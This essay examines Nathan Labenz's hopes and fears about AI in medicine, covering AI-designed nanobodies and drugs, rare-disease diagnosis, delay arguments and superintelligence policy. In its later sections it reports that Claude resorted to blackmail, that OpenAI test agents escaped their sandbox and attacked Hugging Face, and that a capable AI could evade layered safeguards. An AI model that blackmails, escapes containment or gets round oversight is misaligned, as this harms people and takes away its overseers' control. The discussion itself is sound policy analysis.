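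The agents produced 92 designs. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the study, reports that in the laboratory one altered nanobody gained binding to two newer variants, JN.1 and KP.3, and another gained binding to JN.1. Both also bound to the original virus, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026). These two are only about 2% of the designs, but two good leads are a useful result from a few days of computing.

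Labenz's show notes called the nanobodies "novel COVID treatments". He repeated the claim to Erkers, saying that the Stanford and MIT projects had both ended up "creating new treatments" for diseases that had evolved to evade the old ones. Neither project had created a treatment. A nanobody can bind to a virus without stopping it from infecting cells, and even one that blocks infection must be safe and last long enough in the body to work. The virus can also evolve faster than a trial can finish. Like Labenz, the commentary overstated the result, calling the nanobodies "functional therapeutic molecules". Zou was more careful, describing "promising binding" and saying that laboratory validation was "still critical".

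The same episode covered InterPLM, another project from Zou's group, which examines the internals of a language model trained on protein sequences to find out what it has learned. In the 2026 episode, Labenz explained why this is hard. A network has far fewer internal values than concepts to represent, so each value helps to represent many concepts. A tool called a sparse autoencoder can separate the concepts. When researchers at Anthropic used it to find the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge in their Claude model and strengthened it, Claude kept bringing the conversation back to the bridge. Applied to the protein model, the same technique revealed recurring patterns that were new to biologists. This is better evidence for Labenz's claim that AI understands biology than the nanobodies are, because it suggests the model had learned some biology that nobody had taught it. But biologists would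 still have to find out what the patterns do and whether any of them matter in disease.

### Genes for rare diseases

In January 2025 Labenz interviewed Catherine Brownstein, a geneticist at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School, for The Cognitive Revolution's *Gene Hunting with o1-pro*. OpenAI had given her a grant to use ChatGPT Pro, which included its o1-pro model, to help find the genes behind rare diseases. A patient's genome can contain thousands to millions of variants that might explain an illness, and the research on them changes constantly. In OpenAI's *Catherine Brownstein* (2024), she said, "There's 20,000 genes, you can't keep everything straight. But AI can."

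According to Labenz's show notes, frontier models were "revolutionizing" the diagnosis of rare diseases. In a later study, Brownstein and her colleagues used OpenAI's o3 Deep Research to reanalyse 376 cases that specialists had been unable to solve. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) reports that the model produced leads for 18 diagnoses. Clinical Lab Products explained that the model connected the patient's symptoms, the inheritance pattern and the published evidence in a written argument that human reviewers could check.

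The team had first tried the method on patients whose diagnoses were already known. TechInformed reported that, in repeated runs, it found the correct gene and variant in 48 of 51 solved cases and the correct diagnosis in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. Such tests are quick and cheap, so by Labenz's rule diagnosis should advance faster than drug development, as seems to be happening.

Still, only 18 of the 376 cases (4.8%) were solved. The 18 answers may mean a great deal to those families, especially after experts had given up, but the other 358 cases remained unsolved. LabMedica pointed out that the researchers didn't test newer models, so the result may understate what AI can do now. OpenAI supplied the model and also has a stake in the result, because its charitable foundation is paying for the next phase. Many rare diseases have no treatment even once they are diagnosed.

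### The ten-year hope

The clinical record is more encouraging than Labenz's two favourite examples, though it is still short. One of the clearest cases is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is usually fatal. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a phase 2 trial in which 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. At the highest dose, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each of those two groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the margins of error overlapped. The trial mainly tested safety, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

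Zasocitinib, a pill that treats psoriasis but does not cure it, has gone further. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had met its main goals in two phase 3 trials. It came out of a collaboration that used Schrödinger's software, which combines physics simulations with machine learning, so whether it counts as "AI-designed" is debatable.

In October 2026 a patient with a resistant *E. coli* infection received a treatment that AI had designed for them. The start-up Radical Numerics (2026) used its Omnii-1 model to design phages, viruses that infect and kill bacteria. *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection* (Bender, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that existing phage therapies had also failed against the bacteria. The phage mixture eliminated the patient's bacteria in the laboratory, but the company hasn't said whether the patient got better,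 according to EconoTimes' *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* (2026). Treatments like this could shorten the feedback loop because doctors can test a mixture on a patient's own bacteria before using it, though few diseases allow such a direct test.

A great many cures could still arrive by 2036, but curing a majority of diseases by then looks unlikely. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and prepare for trials and seven years to get through them. If AI eliminated the first stage, the total would fall from 11 years to seven. A cure would then have to enter trials by 2029 to be available in 2036, and most drugs that enter trials fail.

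Labenz's best chance of being right is that AI raises that success rate. Most drugs that enter trials fail, often because the target matters little in people or the drug is unsafe. If AI understands biology as well as he hopes, it could choose better targets and safer molecules, so the same number of trials would yield more cures, even if they ran no faster. Rentosertib is an early sign that this might work, but one small trial can't show that AI has raised the success rate overall.

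Much also depends on what he means by "the majority of human diseases". TechInformed cites a US National Institutes of Health figure of more than 10,000 rare diseases. If he is counting diseases one by one, a majority would mean thousands of separate cures, many for conditions with too few patients to fill an ordinary trial. If he means most of the illness and death that people suffer, far fewer treatments, for heart disease, cancer, dementia and infections, would be enough. This is easier to imagine, but those treatments would still have to go through trials, some of them long.

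Gains in life expectancy take the longest to confirm. Researchers can learn within weeks whether an antibiotic works, but may need decades to learn whether a drug for ageing extends people's lives. Blood tests or other early measures of ageing could shorten the wait if they reliably predicted how long people live, but researchers would first have to follow people for years to establish that they do.

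## How he weighs the benefits against the dangers

Labenz wants cures as soon as possible, but he fears some of the research that might produce them fastest. He argues that if we delay useful AI, people will die of diseases that a better model could have helped to cure. He also thinks that AI systems improving themselves without human control could kill far more people than any delay would. He would therefore hold back only the work that carries this extreme risk and speed up the rest.

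He took a similar position before his son fell ill. In the 2024 conversation that he re-released on The Cognitive Revolution, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse reminded him that he had called himself an "adoption accelerationist" and a hyperscaling pauser. He said he wanted everyone to have the models that already existed, and wanted developers to adapt them to fields such as law and medicine. He gave the example of Harvey, a legal AI company for which OpenAI had trained GPT-4 further on legal material. He recalled that evaluators preferred the result to the original more than 90% of the time, and guessed that the training had added only 10 to 20% to the computing power used. But he favoured a short pause in hyperscaling, which means building models with ten or a hundred times more computing power. The pause would come either at once or after one more generation of models, so that researchers could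 catch up on how the models work. He said he would be willing to chain himself to a fence over the issue at some point, but not yet.

### The cost of delay

Labenz had long accepted in principle that delaying AI leads to deaths, but in the cancer episode of The Cognitive Revolution, he said he now felt this much more deeply. He imagined losing a child to a disease that AI would learn to cure a year or two later. He already had an AI doctor. Next he wanted an AI cancer researcher that could study everything known about one patient, even one whose disease was almost unique, and look for a cure. If society delays that, he said, "people will die that wouldn't otherwise have to die".

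The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will eventually die. Suppose a person has 40 years left, and superintelligence would give them 1,000 years if it went well and kill them at once if it didn't. Even with a 90% chance of death, their expected remaining life would be 100 years, so the gamble would be worth taking. But nobody has evidence that superintelligence would let people live for 1,000 years. Bostrom also considers only people already alive, which leaves out the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent.

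The sum also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, when the practical choice is often between now and later. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence ended all death on arrival, a one-year delay would save more of the people now alive than would die during it, provided the delay cut the chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 10%, the delay would be justified if a year of safety work could remove a thirteenth of the danger. Bostrom favours a pause in many of his scenarios, but a brief one that begins once developers have the technology and are about to deploy it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

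Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, thinks a short delay would do patients little harm. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, recorded on 4 August 2026, he pointed out that a drug found with AI's help may still need ten years of research and approval. If biologists had to use models six months behind the best, patients would wait at most six months longer. A delay of a few months would matter greatly only if AI were improving explosively, and in that case he thinks people should be frightened enough to slow down. This fits Labenz's view that medicine has a slow feedback loop. But six months is a long time for somebody with a fatal disease, and Mowshowitz accepted that some people would die. He was more worried about useful technology being held up for decades.

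### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Labenz has endorsed more than a short delay. He signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

A few weeks later, in the cancer episode, he stood by his signature. He said that, given his son's favourable prognosis, an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" was probably more likely than the cancer to kill the boy. He was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. He had told Beatrice Erkers that a company with 500 very good researchers might soon have the equivalent of five million, and could lose control of what they were creating.

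His comparison is consistent with his own estimate of the danger, a p(doom) of 10 to 90% that he gave in February 2026. The best published evidence on the cancer is a trial of the immunotherapy rituximab that Minard-Colin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. Among children with high-risk lymphomas, mostly Burkitt lymphoma, 95.1% of those given rituximab with chemotherapy were alive after three years, against 87.3% of those given chemotherapy alone. Any one child's chances may differ from these averages, but even the bottom of Labenz's range is about twice the 5% death rate in the rituximab group, though slightly below the 13% rate in the chemotherapy-only group.

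The researchers' figures, however, came from counting patients, whereas Labenz's p(doom) is a guess. It has no date attached and may include catastrophes that don't kill everyone or don't begin with recursive self-improvement. He doesn't take the number very seriously. He likes the joke that nobody gets more than one significant digit in estimating it, and a friend advised him to argue less about p(doom) and more about how to change it.

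Meeting the conditions for lifting the prohibition could take a very long time. In the February conversation on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz called it one of the strangest things in the world that well-informed people still disagreed about AI almost as much as they had years earlier. If they kept disagreeing indefinitely, a broad scientific consensus would never form, the prohibition would be permanent, and any patient whose cure required superintelligence would never get it. Labenz's position therefore depends on getting most of the benefits from less powerful AI.

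### What he would regulate

Labenz calls himself a lifelong techno-optimist libertarian and expects to oppose most of the AI rules that ordinary politicians propose. He wants self-driving cars, and he doesn't want the law to stop chatbots from giving medical advice or therapy. He regards such bans as "guild style protectionism". But he thinks governments should step in when a company tries to automate AI research. He compares this to a dangerous high-energy experiment, which nobody should run in secret, especially when the people running it say it might go very badly.

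He would also like governments to address the race between companies. He once asked Joe Hudson, an executive coach whose clients include Sam Altman, whether any AI developer would ever stop because it could not go further responsibly. Hudson said no, although he thought everyone he had met at these companies took the dangers seriously. He said they are problem solvers and would treat the danger as one more problem to solve.

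By the summer of 2026, many of the companies' own employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the companies increasingly agreed that they might soon have to slow down, but none could risk doing so alone. This supports Labenz's view that voluntary restraint will not be enough.

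Mowshowitz told Labenz that delaying public releases could backfire, because companies would keep using their unreleased models for AI research and move further ahead of everyone else. Mowshowitz would instead restrict training runs and the computing power that companies can use for unreleased models. These limits suit Labenz's aims much better than delayed releases, which would keep useful models from patients while companies continued the research he fears.

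In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argued that the two camps are closer than they sound. The statement's opponents want progress that is very fast by historical standards. Most of its signatories want AI to progress at least that fast and object only to something far faster.

Compulsory insurance also appeals to Labenz. Insurers would have to estimate how dangerous each AI system was and charge accordingly, and perhaps a developer couldn't release a system that nobody would insure. He told Erkers he had made a very small investment in the AI Underwriting Company, which hopes to build this kind of market. Insurance suits harms that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for. No insurer could pay for the end of civilisation, or calculate its probability from past cases. For the extreme risks that worry Labenz most, compulsory insurance would effectively ban whatever systems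 the insurers happened to fear.

### Narrow AI and general AI

To get the benefits of AI without superintelligence, Labenz favours Eric Drexler's proposal for comprehensive AI services, in which many specialised systems replace one general agent. On The Cognitive Revolution, he summed up its appeal as "safety through narrowness". A chess program, for example, can beat every human at chess but will never do anything else. He compared general superintelligence to cocaine, which is dangerous in its purified form even though people in the Andes chew coca leaves all their lives without trouble. He thinks a mixture of limited systems would be more stable than one concentrated intelligence, and it could include a superhuman system for defending against biological weapons.

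However, his own best examples relied on general AI. He got the warning about his son's blood test from general frontier models, and the advice about mould in his basement depended on that generality. General models also ran the specialised tools in Stanford's virtual lab.

Neither example required superintelligence, though, because general models from 2024 and 2025 were good enough. His evidence therefore supports a compromise in which general models of roughly that ability operate specialised tools, which may be far better than any human at their one task. A prohibition on superintelligence would still allow both the models and the tools.

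The AI cancer researcher he wants is harder to fit into this compromise. It would have to read the literature, form hypotheses, write software, plan experiments and learn from the results. An AI that could do all this for cancer could probably do much of it for AI research. The automated AI researcher should arrive first under Labenz's rule about feedback loops, because its experiments run on computers. Limiting what AI systems can do would then not block the one he most fears without also blocking the one he most wants. Governments would have to limit what companies use the systems for, which is harder to check.

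Drexler's proposal also allows for automated AI research. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected specialised services to take over AI development, so AI could still improve very quickly in a world of narrow systems. Labenz told Erkers that he didn't know how to get from the present race to Drexler's vision before somebody automated AI research, and called this perhaps the toughest question about the proposal.

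In February 2026 he also said that AI might level off at tasks worth "a quarter's worth of work", about three months for a person, and he thought that might be great news. Such systems could do most office jobs but couldn't carry out plans that take years. He couldn't rule this out, but he knew of no reason why progress should stop there. Even a plateau might not be safe. Many AI research projects take less than three months, and a company could run a million copies of the system at once, which together might find a way past the plateau.

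Some people doubt that general AI can be held at any safe level, and Hastings-Woodhouse explained why to Labenz in 2024. She had read that anyone could now reproduce GPT-2, one of the best language models of 2019, for $20. If costs keep falling like that, a pause at the big companies only delays the day when small groups can build something dangerous. It might be better to develop the technology while only a few companies can, since they can be watched. Labenz replied that a frontier model requires far more data and equipment than anyone has at home, and that the public would take at least a couple of years to catch up with the leaders. That time would be useful for safety research, but his answer implies that a limit on large companies would work only temporarily.

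### Why he became more hopeful

By February 2026 Labenz was a little more optimistic than he had been a few years earlier. When he first read Eliezer Yudkowsky, he had pictured a small, extremely intelligent system that would pursue some arbitrary goal without understanding what people care about. The models he now used understood this fairly well. He said he would rather give access to his email to Claude than to a human assistant he had interviewed a couple of times, although he knew Claude had resorted to blackmail in some cases.

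He was also reassured by how much computing power the best models need. Only a few companies can afford it, and he considered the three leaders at least reasonably responsible. Because their models are roughly equal, he thought none was likely to overpower all the rest. He borrowed an analogy from Mark Zuckerberg, who has said that Meta keeps spammers under control largely because it has far more computing power than they do.

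Labenz often asks researchers whether anyone has a method that would "really work" to keep AI safe, and says basically nobody does. He hopes that many partial measures will add up. Developers could train models to behave better, monitor what they do, and use mathematical proofs to make software secure. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, test wastewater for new diseases, and prepare vaccines that can be adapted quickly. If three safeguards each missed one failure in ten, and they failed independently, all three together would miss one in a thousand. But a capable AI trying to escape control would look for a way past all three.

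His hosts that day, Owen Zhang and Will Sanok Dufallo, questioned his optimism. They said it was no surprise that models trained on human language could discuss human values. They argued that the old worry was about agents that pursue goals over long periods, and that developers are now building those by rewarding models for success, though nobody knows how to write a reward that fully captures what people want. Labenz called this "a pretty good argument" and said he had not started out very optimistic.

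### Racing China to cure cancer

Labenz hates the idea, shared by many people in Washington, that American companies should stay ahead of China and then use their lead to make superintelligence safe. He says the lead is a matter of months, which is too short to solve problems that researchers have been working on for years. He likes to say that "the real aliens in this situation are the AIs, not the Chinese". He would rather the two countries built trust while they still can, perhaps through a joint laboratory for the most sensitive research, modelled on the European physics centre CERN.

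Labenz does want the two governments to compete at curing cancer. In the cancer episode he proposed a "Cancer Cure Olympics", with a table of gold medals for cures. He reasoned that both governments like to win and that the whole world would benefit whoever came first. He was also ashamed that the leaders of China, Russia and North Korea had been talking about lifespans of 150 years while Western leaders offered nothing similar.

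A race for cures would be much safer than a race for superintelligence, because a country loses nothing when its rival cures a disease. But the quickest way to win might be to build a very capable general AI and use it to work on cancer. Unless the competing governments also agreed on limits, a race for cures could speed up the race for superintelligence.

Labenz said in February that he hoped to visit China, and he had done so by August. He told Mowshowitz that the Chinese government already reviews AI models before their release and has sometimes imposed real delays. If so, it has the means to enforce an agreement on its own companies.

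### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Labenz, who nicknamed the incident "OpenFace", suggested to Mowshowitz that it could reflect anything from recklessness at OpenAI to "terrifying fundamentals" in the technology, so it would be more frightening if OpenAI turned out to have been careful.

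Introducing their conversation, Labenz said it was now clear that AI safety researchers had been right to worry about AIs taking extreme actions to pursue arbitrary goals. He added that Claude had misbehaved in similar ways, despite Anthropic's greater emphasis on training it in good principles. That weakens one of his main reasons for optimism in February, when he praised Anthropic for showing that an AI might in some sense love humanity.

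Mowshowitz also challenged Labenz's hope that many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check. He argued that if no one system is in charge, competition will push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until humans have little say, but that putting one system or company in charge gives enormous power to whoever controls it. Labenz had acknowledged the first danger in February, and in August he said there was still no good answer to how to prevent catastrophic misuse without concentrating power.

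He was still enthusiastic about using AI, and said that same month how much he valued its help during his son's treatment. But the danger now seemed more immediate to him. In November 2025 he had said that companies must not start recursive self-improvement without understanding their systems much better, and now he said it seemed to be beginning.

He raised one modest change that companies could agree on, giving outside reviewers more time to examine a model before its release. He also asked Mowshowitz when he would start campaigning for a global pause. Mowshowitz said he would do so when AI was about to automate AI research on a large scale, or when misuse threatened to wreck the world. In his introduction, Labenz suggested that the first of these might be close but did not call for a global pause.
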